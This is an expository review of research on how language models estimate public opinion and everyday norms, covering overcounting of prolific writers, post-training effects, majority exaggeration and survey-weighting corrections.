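Suppose 1,000 posts discuss the park. In 400 of them, supporters of loose dogs use the same slogan, "dogs need to run". The other 600 posts oppose loose dogs, but for six reasons that each appear in 100 posts. A model that matched these frequencies would give the slogan a probability of 40% and each opposing reason 10%. Opposition would still total 60%, but the slogan would be the most likely single reply, so a model that always gave its most likely reply would support loose dogs every time.

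The same arithmetic can make a model seem to favor correct answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies should give each side 50%. But if many wrong answers are possible, the model may split the wrong side's 50% among them, making the correct answer more probable than any single wrong one. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-generating procedure could have produced.

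When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answers 59.0% of the probability, somewhat more than frequency alone would predict. Smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong answers followed a consistent false rule, the correct answers received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. About half of the gap from 50% disappeared on problems where the correct and wrong answers were equally long. With one other false rule, which changed only part of each calculation, the correct answers received more probability than the wrong ones. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct answers' share fell from about 55% to about 43% when the model could learn to predict from the problem which wrong answer would appear. Even then, the correct answer got more probability than that particular wrong one.

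Training can therefore move a model away from the frequencies in its text, but this seems to depend on how predictable an answer is, not just on whether it is true. Political and moral views are probably more like the consistent false rule than the random errors, because a person's reasons for a view tend to fit together. If so, a reasonable first guess is that a model weights competing opinions by their share of the text, though the evidence is weak because it comes from small models and mathematics problems.

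Models also respond to who makes a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, places and organisations. They attributed each fact to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. In general, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

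The preference for accounts with more followers is a direct effect of in-degree. A well-connected author can gain influence over an answer without writing more if the text the model reads includes follower counts, which a corpus of bare posts would lack.

Repetition could overturn these preferences, and it affected the models far more than the number of people behind a claim. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways. The models shifted towards the users' claim by an average of 33.9 points when two users made it in separate tables, and by 30.0 points when the same user's table appeared twice. The shift was 6.2 points when one table named both users as its sources, so that the claim had two supporters but appeared only once.

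This is similar to counting 36 texts by one author as if they came from 36 authors, although here the repetition was in the prompt instead of the training data, and the claims were about facts instead of opinions. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. That training taught the model to discount repeated claims in its prompt, but did not address what it had already learned from repeated claims in pretraining.

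## How accurately models estimate opinions and norms

Recent models do very well at estimating which everyday behaviours Americans consider acceptable, a task on which a model with a badly distorted picture of other people should do poorly. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 how appropriate Americans would find 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus and reading in church. Its estimates were closer to the average American rating than the ratings of any of the 555 participants.

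### Everyday behaviour in the United States

The scenarios paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The model had to predict the average rating, so the task tested its estimate of the injunctive norm (what other people approve of) rather than its own view.

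The researchers scored people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance from the survey figure, ignoring whether an estimate was too high or too low. If m<sub>i</sub> is the estimate for scenario i, s<sub>i</sub> is the survey average and n is the number of scenarios, then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - s_i|$$

| | Mean absolute error (scale of 0 to 9) | Participants with a larger error |
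|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Participants could answer only in whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates in the same way, the models were still more accurate than at least 96% of participants. Part of the remaining error is noise in the survey, whose averages had a median standard error of 0.32.

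The comparison favors the models, though, because the participants gave their own ratings rather than trying to predict an average. Strimling and colleagues argue that when people rate appropriateness, they are mostly reporting a shared standard. That seems reasonable for shouting in church, but less so for anything people disagree about. Suppose we scored the townspeople this way on loose dogs, counting a "no" as a guess of 0% and a "yes" as a guess of 100%. The 800 opponents would be off by 20 percentage points and the 200 supporters by 80. A model that put support at 35% would be off by 15 points, a smaller error than any townsperson's.

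A follow-up by the same researchers, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this problem by asking 320 people to estimate the American averages. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong judgments even when asked to estimate an average. But people erred in different ways, so averaging their estimates made them far more accurate, while the models made errors similar to one another's and gained little from averaging. Combining estimates from people and models gave the most accurate results.

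The errors that models share offer some clues about their source. In the first study, all four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, with estimates between 6.1 and 7.5 when the survey average was 4.6. They also greatly underestimated how acceptable people find mumbling at the movies. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films are full of romantic scenes in cinemas but rarely show the people nearby being annoyed. That would be reporting bias rather than an effect of some people writing more than others.

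The study had no separate ratings from heavy writers, so it can't show whether the errors lean towards their views. A model could get these good results by reporting how much of its training text expresses each view, because people who post constantly probably feel the same way about belching in an elevator as everyone else. Everyday manners are therefore a weak test of whether prolific authors distort a model's estimates.

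### Right order, wrong levels

GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5, but by another measure it was the best of the four. Its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation between scenarios, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4. That percentage is the square of the correlation,

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,s)}{\sigma_m\,\sigma_s}$$

where σ<sub>m</sub> and σ<sub>s</sub> are the standard deviations of the estimates and the survey figures. The correlation is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the survey. It doesn't change if we add 15 to every estimate, or halve the distances between them, as with these two imaginary models of the town:

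| Residents in favour of | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs off the leash | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Later closing time for the pub | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| A lower speed limit | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Free parking on Sundays | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Mean absolute error | | 15 points | 10 points |
| Correlation with the survey | | 1 | 1 |

Both models rank the four proposals correctly by popularity. But Model A overestimates support for a later closing time, showing a majority in favor when most residents oppose it, and Model B makes the town look far more evenly divided than it is. A user could rely on either model to identify the most popular proposal, but not on Model A to determine whether most people support a proposal.

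Neither measure shows the direction of the errors, which is needed to tell whether prolific authors skew the estimates. If a model reports text shares as population shares, it should overestimate views that heavy writers favour and underestimate views they don't. Checking this requires the signed error, m<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>, and a measure of either what heavy writers think or how often each view appears in the text. None of the studies in this section measured both on the same questions.

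### The same behaviour in ninety societies

The good results for the United States don't carry over to comparisons between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate each of 150 scenarios, which combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations. They compared the models' estimates with each society's average ratings in a survey of 25,422 people, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*.

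The models ranked scenarios well within a single society, with average correlations between .83 and .87, but they could barely rank societies on a single scenario. The average correlation across societies was between .23 and .33, depending on the model, and correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised it only to between .26 and .40. A model might estimate correctly that people in Poland mind arguing at a party more than talking at one, but estimate poorly whether they mind arguing more than people in Japan do.

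The models also underestimated how much societies differ. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. The ratio averaged between .43 and .49, where 1 would mean the model got the size of the differences right. A general tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain this, because within each society the models' ratings covered a range 1.3 to 1.6 times as wide as the survey's.

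Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For kissing on the mouth, GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation of .62 with the survey across societies, compared with .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The models did better on behaviour that respondents associated with vulgarity. The researchers suggest this may be because people discuss such cultural differences more explicitly in text. Travel writers, for example, are more likely to warn readers about kissing in public than to mention local attitudes to reading a newspaper.

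Most of the survey's respondents were university students, and the samples weren't representative of their countries. But the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation across societies only from .28 to .30.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents. On average across societies, GPT-5.4 was closer to the local average than 46% of respondents were, and Claude Opus 4.6 was closer than 82%. Both models' results varied widely between societies, with GPT-5.4's ranging from 2% to 92%.

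When the question named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. But when the ratings given without a named society were compared with people's survey answers in each society, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest. Someone in Brazil who asks whether it is rude to argue at a party, without naming a country, may therefore get an answer based on a somewhat inaccurate estimate of American norms.

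This default fits the idea that places with more text influence the models more, but the researchers didn't measure how much text each society contributes or separate heavy from light writers within a society. The models made smaller errors in more developed societies, possibly because those societies are better represented online, but most of this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings were spread.

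Asking the models in the local language helped a little. In 16 societies it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, but the extra variation didn't always match the real differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a useful comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in English or Arabic.

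The models were no better at estimating how norms had changed. An earlier survey had collected ratings of 120 scenarios in 26 of the societies about twenty years before, and the researchers asked the models to estimate the ratings for both periods. Across scenarios, Gemini's estimates of the change correlated at .46 with the measured change. The correlations for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were .24 and .23, but both disappeared when the researchers removed the scenarios about listening to music on headphones. A corpus contains text from many years, so a model could in principle mix old norms with new ones, though this test can't show that it does.

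### Political groups in the United States

American political opinion is a harder test than manners, because people who write a lot sometimes disagree with everyone else about it. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's estimates with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The comparison used 84 questions on subjects including abortion, guns, immigration, healthcare, policing, federal spending and the war in Ukraine. The public was divided into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, such as conservative white women, and the model estimated what percentage of each group would choose each answer. Having the model answer as individual members of each group was generally less accurate.

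On average, the model's estimate of a group's mean opinion was off by about 15% of the answer scale, or 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The worst estimate was off by 85% of the scale. The error varied little by race or gender but more by ideology. Compared with moderates, it was 6.5 points larger for very conservative people, 4.6 points larger for conservatives, and about one point larger for the two liberal groups.

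These differences don't closely match how much each group writes. Moderates' opinions were the easiest to estimate, even though people who call themselves very liberal or very conservative are heavily overrepresented among prolific political tweeters. Moderates may also be easier to guess because a group with mixed views tends to have an average near the middle of the scale. The larger errors for conservatives would be expected if they had written less of the training text than liberals. But the error is an absolute distance, so it doesn't show whether the model made conservatives look too moderate or too extreme.

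The results for individual issues are tentative. Gong and colleagues converted the wording of each question into 100 numbers, looked for numbers that predicted the model's errors, and then checked which topics those numbers were associated with. They suggest that the model did better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender, though the associations were moderate (correlations of .43 and .48). Pew found that heavy tweeters differed from other users on whether women face obstacles that men don't, so if prolific authors caused large errors, the model might be expected to do poorly on gender. The finding, if it holds up, is therefore weak evidence against that idea. However, pollsters ask about abortion, race and gender constantly, and the model's training data extended past the survey's release in March 2023, so it might have learned the answers from published results.

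Models also misjudge people's political contacts. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared social networks generated by models with people's own reports of how many Democrats and Republicans they knew. The generated networks gave Democratic voters and nonvoters too few Republican contacts. Three models also gave Republican voters too many Republican contacts, so their networks showed the parties as more separate than people report. Two other models gave Republican voters too few. Larger models made much the same errors as smaller ones. The study doesn't test estimates of opinion, but a model that exaggerates the separation between parties could mislead users about which views they are likely to encounter.

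### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Worldwide, 69% of people say they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people think only 43% of others would. Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether models could predict perceived, not actual, support in 125 countries.

Some prompts gave only the country's name, while others also gave the actual percentage of people there who were willing to contribute. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points.

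| | Country name only | Country name and actual support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

Giving the models the actual figure helped Claude and Llama but made GPT-4o mini and Gemini worse, because they relied on it too heavily and so underestimated how badly people misjudge one another. These are small or older models, and current ones may well do better.

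The results with more information are weak evidence of what the models learned from text. When the researchers supplied the full set of national statistics but attached the wrong country names, the errors hardly changed. The models mostly used the numbers in the prompt, and a simple regression trained on the same statistics was about as accurate as Claude. The country-name column is more relevant here, and its errors of 8 or 9 points are fairly small compared with the 26-point gap between actual and perceived support.

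The models did worse in countries where fewer people use the internet, although internet use explained at most a quarter of the variation in error. On perceived support for 24 American climate policies, the average error was 3.7 points for Llama, 8.3 for Claude and 17.0 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini gave no usable answers.

Powdthavee and Geiger didn't study heavy writers either, but their study points to a risk that the other studies miss. People who underestimate support for climate action presumably write as if few others cared, and models learn from that text. A model could then repeat the public's mistake when a user asks about actual support. Powdthavee and Geiger didn't test this. Their results show only that the models' estimates of the mistaken belief can be reasonably accurate, which would help a user who asks how much support people think there is, but could mislead one who asks how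 much there actually is.

### Polls taken after training

All of these surveys took place before at least some of the models finished training, so good results may come from memory. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* avoids this problem by using 250 questions from polls newer than any of the models. The models had to estimate the percentage of the population that would choose each answer, without searching the web.

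The researchers express a model's accuracy as the number of people in a random sample that would estimate opinion with the same average squared error. If a fraction θ of the population holds a view, a random sample of n people gives an estimate with an expected squared error of θ(1 − θ)/n. When opinion splits 60 to 40, a sample of 100 people is typically off by 4.9 percentage points, a sample of 49 by 7 points and a sample of 7 by about 18.

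On the new polls, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 49 respondents, and the weakest of the sixteen models was worth 7. On the 961 older questions, the range was 6 to 23. The new polls may have been easier, because they came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On surveys with wide coverage of Africa, Latin America and the rest of the world, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

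An average like this can hide serious mistakes. On three-quarters of the older questions, the best model was more accurate than 23 respondents would be. But the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its total squared error. Prolific authors might have skewed the model's estimate of the majority view on some of those questions, but the study doesn't examine what such authors think about them.

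The models also made largely the same errors. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen models raised the estimates' worth on the new polls from 49 respondents to 50. The researchers think the models probably learned from much the same public record and lack the same information. A skew common to their training texts would also produce this pattern, so agreement among several chatbots doesn't confirm that their answer is right.

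Within the United States, the models estimated differences between groups better than they estimated overall levels. When asked directly about a group such as young voters, Fable was as accurate as a survey of 27 members of that group. When the researchers instead took the real result for the whole population and added Fable's estimate of how far the group differed from it, the result was as accurate as a survey of 116 members. In the town, a model might put support for loose dogs at 35% among all residents and 50% among dog owners. If a survey finds that overall support is 20%, adding the model's 15-point difference gives an estimate of 35% for dog owners. This works when the model's errors for the group and the whole population are similar. The 90-society study suggests that it would work less well between countries, where the models got the differences wrong.

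### Trump, Harris and the heavy tweeters

Opinion of Donald Trump is a better test case than church manners, because surveys have recorded how people who post heavily feel about him. Pew found that people who strongly disapproved of him wrote well over their share of tweets about national politics. A model that learned about public opinion from such text should therefore greatly underestimate his popularity.

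*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses answers that other researchers collected from models almost daily during the 2024 election campaign. The models predicted what percentage of voters would report a favourable opinion of each candidate in exit polls. The paper compares these predictions with five national polls from July to October.

The estimates for Trump were mostly within 5 to 10 points of the polls, lower than two of them and higher than the other three. All nine model configurations that gave usable answers for Kamala Harris overestimated her favourability. Their median estimate was about 60% favourable, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave estimates above 80%. Models with internet access weren't consistently more accurate.

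The Harris errors are in the direction one would expect if left-leaning writers dominated the text. Parikh and colleagues mention unrepresentative training data as a possible cause but didn't test it. They also note that Harris had only recently entered the race, while the training data probably contained a decade of varied coverage of Trump. That explanation would fit the earlier argument that published polls can outweigh the balance of opinion in posts. But her late entry can't fully explain the errors, since pollsters had been asking about her throughout her vice presidency.

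The results also call for caution because the prompt asked about people who would vote, while three of the five polls covered all adults. The models are now old, and with only two candidates, something peculiar to Harris could explain the difference. The Trump result is more informative, because the views of heavy writers were known in advance and the models' errors didn't consistently lean towards them. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a model's estimate of national opinion just reproduces the balance of opinion in political posts. It doesn't rule out a skewed corpus, since the tweets that Pew counted may not have been in these models' training data.

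## Other causes of the same errors and how to tell them apart

Prolific left-leaning writers are one possible reason GPT-4o estimated Kamala Harris's favourability at above 80%. Post-training could also have pushed the model's answers that way, the model could have exaggerated a modest lead, or the wording of the question could have affected the number.

Such causes can't be told apart from one wrong estimate. Suppose 20% of people support loose dogs, each supporter writes twice as much as each opponent, and a model estimates support at 33%. By the odds formula, 33% is the view's share of the text, so the model may be reproducing that share. But a model that doubles the odds of any proposal would also give 33%, and so would one that pulls every estimate towards an even split by taking the square root of the odds. A second question that both sides write about equally separates the three explanations.

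| | Loose dogs (20% in favour) | Free Sunday parking (80% in favour) |
|---|---|---|
| Overcounting heavy writers | 33% | 80% |
| Leaning towards any proposal | 33% | 89% |
| Pulling estimates towards an even split | 33% | 67% |

### Raters and sample conversations

The best-known evidence that post-training changes a model's opinions comes from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. For each question, they took the probabilities that a model gave to the answers and calculated

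$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here N is the number of answer options and W is the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows average scores for a base model, which was only pretrained, and a later OpenAI model trained further on human feedback.

| | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
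|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of poorer people and moderates, and the post-trained model's were closest to those of richer people and liberals. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the post-trained model's profile resembles that of the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier system, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. But the post-trained model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, and no large group agrees that closely. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to the base models, so post-training doesn't always cause this shift.

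Later work makes it harder to attribute the errors to raters who are liberal graduates. Developers often use raters' judgments to train a reward model, which scores possible replies during post-training. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA questions and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

Reward models also carry over preferences from pretraining, because developers usually build them from existing language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored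 "Freedom" highest. The researchers found a similar difference in the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Scores for single words are not estimates of public opinion, but they show that an opinion can pass through post-training without coming from the raters.

In *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), most of the change in the models' answers came from training on sample conversations, before any training on preferences. The researchers repeatedly tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during post-training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on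 Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and replies, instead raised the model's support for immigration by 15 points. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on pairs of better and worse replies changes little, because both replies usually take similar stances. Their figures for climate change are less clear, since two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points.

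Post-training can also hide a model's leanings. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and completed a sentence about abortion with an argument for access. The post-trained model described the healthcare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

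Tam found that the post-trained model still had the internal pattern that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text, and that amplifying it could bring back partisan writing. Balanced answers are therefore weak evidence that a model learned from a balanced corpus. Tam also suggests that the left lean that many earlier studies found may come from questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, but it is a reason to test base models as well as chatbots.

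The evidence so far concerns the positions that models take. Post-training seems to slightly improve their estimates of what the public thinks. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economic questions that Pew asked in 2019. They measured error as the percentage of responses that would have to change to match the survey, averaged over the American public and six groups within it.

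| | Error when stating percentages | Error when answering as respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 23.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 21.3% | 45.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 27.8% | 24.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 18.5% | 42.7% |

Giving every answer the same percentage would have produced an error of 27.1%, so the base models either contained little information about the distribution of opinion or couldn't express it. Post-training improved the stated percentages in two of the three pairs, but it made the simulated respondents much less realistic in all three. Post-training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these models' errors in stating percentages, although it could still have biased their estimates on particular questions.

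### Exaggerating the majority

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) proposes that chatbots exaggerate whichever opinion is most common in a group. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd whose views people adopt without thinking.) The researchers asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models to answer questions on abortion and unauthorised immigration as members of 395 groups, each defined by sex, race, education and religion. They compared the answers with a 2020 survey of American voters.

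On abortion, about 40% of the groups had more than 95% of their survey respondents choose the same answer. The answers from GPT-4 and the largest Llama model were that lopsided for about 80% of the groups. On immigration, the share of groups with such lopsided answers was about 30% in the survey and close to 100% for three of the four models. The survey had only about 6,500 respondents, so many of its unanimous groups were probably very small, which would make the real gap between the survey and the models larger.

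Li and colleagues explain the exaggeration with a short proof. Suppose a fraction p<sub>i</sub> of people hold opinion i, and a model gives that opinion with probability q<sub>i</sub>. If the model earns a reward whenever its answer matches a randomly chosen person's, its expected reward is

$$U = \sum_i p_i q_i \le p_{\max}$$

where p<sub>max</sub> is the share of the most common opinion. The model does best by always giving that opinion. If 60% of people hold a view, a model that gives it 60% of the time matches a random person 52% of the time, while a model that always gives it matches 60% of the time.

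Pretraining instead favours probabilities that equal the frequencies in the text, which in this example means 60% rather than 100%. The proof therefore better describes a chatbot that later training rewarded for a single preferred answer, or one that always outputs its most likely reply. Li and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison suggests that the exaggeration arises in post-training. Differences between groups were about 0.7 times their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained versions.

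The paper contrasts this explanation with a "biased sample hypothesis", in which the model has learned from an unrepresentative collection of opinions. Li and colleagues argue that a biased sample isn't enough, because GPT-4's answers changed with the amount of detail it was given about a person. Given a person's sex, race, education and religion, it mostly chose to allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Given less detail, it mostly chose to allow abortion as a personal choice. In a real survey, the answers of small groups add up to those of the larger groups they make up. A biased sample could still cause some of this mismatch, because the researchers weighted the small groups by population, while a corpus weights them by how much they write.

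The two faults can also compound each other. In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 25% held a view that made up 60% of the text. If a model exaggerated majorities by squaring the odds, it would turn an accurate estimate of 25% into 10%, but an estimate of 60% into 69%. Exaggeration can therefore make a minority look even smaller, or make it look even larger if heavy writers have already made it look like the majority.

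### The wording and form of the question

The way researchers question a model can change what they conclude about it. Liu and colleagues asked three models what percentage of a group would choose each answer to a survey question. They also asked the models to respond as a member of the group and measured the probability of each answer. On questions from the World Values Survey, the most likely answer differed between the two methods 37% of the time.

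The researchers also measured how evenly the answers were spread, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal across options). Real survey answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. Researchers who looked only at the probabilities would therefore conclude that the models exaggerate majorities, while those who used the percentages would conclude that the models make people look more divided than they are.

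Some models tend to agree with whatever they read, so the wording of a statement also affects their answers. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) presented each of 12 statements in both a positive and a negated form to separate this tendency from a model's stance. Suppose a model rates "abortions should be legal" at 1.5 on a scale from −2 to +2, and "abortions should not be legal" at 0.5. The average of the two, 1, measures its tendency to agree, and half the difference, 0.5, measures its stance. In most of the six models they tested, the default stance on the topic influenced discussions more than the tendency to agree did.

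Brockers and colleagues also changed one model's stance by training it further on messages from the app Telegram. They made five versions, each trained on 725 messages expressing a different level of agreement that climate change matters, and each version's opinions moved towards those in its messages. They varied the opinions but not the number of messages, so the result doesn't show what happens when a few authors write most of the text.

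### Too little text

A model can also misjudge a group's opinion because the corpus has little or no text by the group, which is a different problem from having plenty of text by unrepresentative members. If 50 randomly chosen residents of a village each wrote one post about dogs, the balance of the posts would typically be within about six percentage points of village opinion, while the town's 2,800 posts give an answer that is 51 points off. But a model might learn nothing from so few posts and answer as if the village were a typical American suburb.

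Counting heavy writers less would improve the model's estimates for the town but not for the village, where it needs more text or a survey. In the 90-society study, models greatly underestimated differences between countries. This looks more like the village's problem, because heavy writers within Japan and within Poland don't obviously explain why a model treats the two countries as nearly alike.

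A model can appear accurate about a country that its training data barely covers. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 32B for percentages without naming a country, then ranked 66 countries and territories by how well their survey results matched its answers. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. It ranked high because Mongolians' answers, like the model's, were spread almost evenly across the options. When the researchers combined the stated percentages with the model's answer probabilities, Mongolia fell to tenth.

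The same effect might explain why the base models in OpinionQA looked most like moderates. A model with no clear opinion spreads its probabilities widely across the possible answers, just as the responses of a group with mixed views are spread widely. Elle's reward models could also have matched some groups this way if they barely distinguished between the possible answers.

### What overcounting alone predicts

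If a model learns how common an opinion is in text and reports that as how common it is among people, its error is the gap given by the covariance formula. The error should therefore lean towards the views of people who write more, and disappear where the amount people write is uncorrelated with their opinions. For a given correlation, it should grow as writing becomes more unequal. Base models should already show the error, because models learn these frequencies during pretraining.

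| Cause | Direction of the error | Where heavy and light writers agree | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcounting heavy writers | Towards heavy writers' views | No error | Already in base models |
| Post-training | Towards the stance of the post-training data | Error can remain | Appears or grows in post-training |
| Exaggerating the majority | Towards the most probable answer | Error remains | Mainly post-training, on current evidence |
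| Form of the question | Changes with format and wording | Error remains | Either |
| Thin coverage | Often towards a better-covered group | Error remains | Already in base models |

No study has yet run the test this table implies. For the same questions, it would require a survey of what people think, a record of how much each of them writes, and estimates from matched base and post-trained models.

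Some existing results narrow the possibilities. Ceron and colleagues found that base models have political leanings that resemble their training text, so post-training can't be the only source of a model's own positions. The estimates of Trump's popularity count against simple overcounting, although he is only one politician and polls about him are very common. The errors for Harris fit overcounting, post-training and exaggeration about equally well.

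A proper test could use the odds formula. For each question, let M be the model's estimate, P the population share, and r again the ratio of supporters' average output to opponents'. Researchers could then fit

$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M} = a + b\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P} + c\,\ln r$$

across many questions. A model that reported population shares accurately would have a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. One that reported text shares would have c = 1 instead. A positive a would mean that the model leans towards agreeing with any proposal, while b would be above 1 if it exaggerates majorities and below 1 if it pulls estimates towards an even split. Comparing c before and after post-training would show whether post-training reduces the influence of heavy writers. The survey results would have to be unpublished or newer than the models.

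The choice of questions matters most for telling overcounting apart from post-training. On many American issues, the people who write the most and the post-training data both lean left, so overcounting and post-training would produce errors in the same direction. Topics on which the right writes more than its share, such as gun control on Twitter or the election in Saxony, would be more informative. If a model overestimated support for the right's position on these topics, overcounting would explain the error much better than left-leaning post-training would.

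## Correcting for degree with methods from network sampling

If overcounting heavy writers causes part of a model's error, a developer could try to count each writer once. Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, because many samples are more likely to include some people than others. Their standard remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each sampled person in inverse proportion to their chance of being sampled.

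### Weights that undo the sampling

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the basic estimator in 1952. Write π<sub>i</sub> for the probability that person i ends up in the sample, and let x<sub>i</sub> again be 1 if they hold the view and 0 if they don't. In a population of N people, the estimated population share is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{x_i}{\pi_i}$$

Someone with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten people if selected and as zero otherwise, so on average they count once. The same is true of everyone else, so the estimate is right on average as long as everyone has some chance of being selected.

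Researchers often don't know N, and they may know only how people's chances compare with one another. Gile and Handcock (2009), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, describe the usual solution, which replaces N with an estimate from the same sample:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum x_i/\pi_i}{\sum 1/\pi_i}$$

Doubling every sampling probability halves both the numerator and the denominator, so relative probabilities are enough. The ratio has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

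In the café, where only the owner wanted dogs off the leash, a degree-biased sample put support at 50%. The owner is four times as likely to be picked as any one customer, so each pick of the owner should get a quarter of the weight. If 50 of 100 picks land on the owner, those picks count as 12.5 and the other 50 count in full. The estimate is 12.5/62.5, or 20%, which is correct.

### Recruiting through acquaintances

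The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 for groups that have no membership list, such as people who inject drugs. Researchers start with a few members they know and give each a small number of coupons to pass on to others in the group. Participants usually receive a payment for each person they recruit. Researchers also ask participants how many members of the group they know, because someone who knows many members has more chances to receive a coupon.

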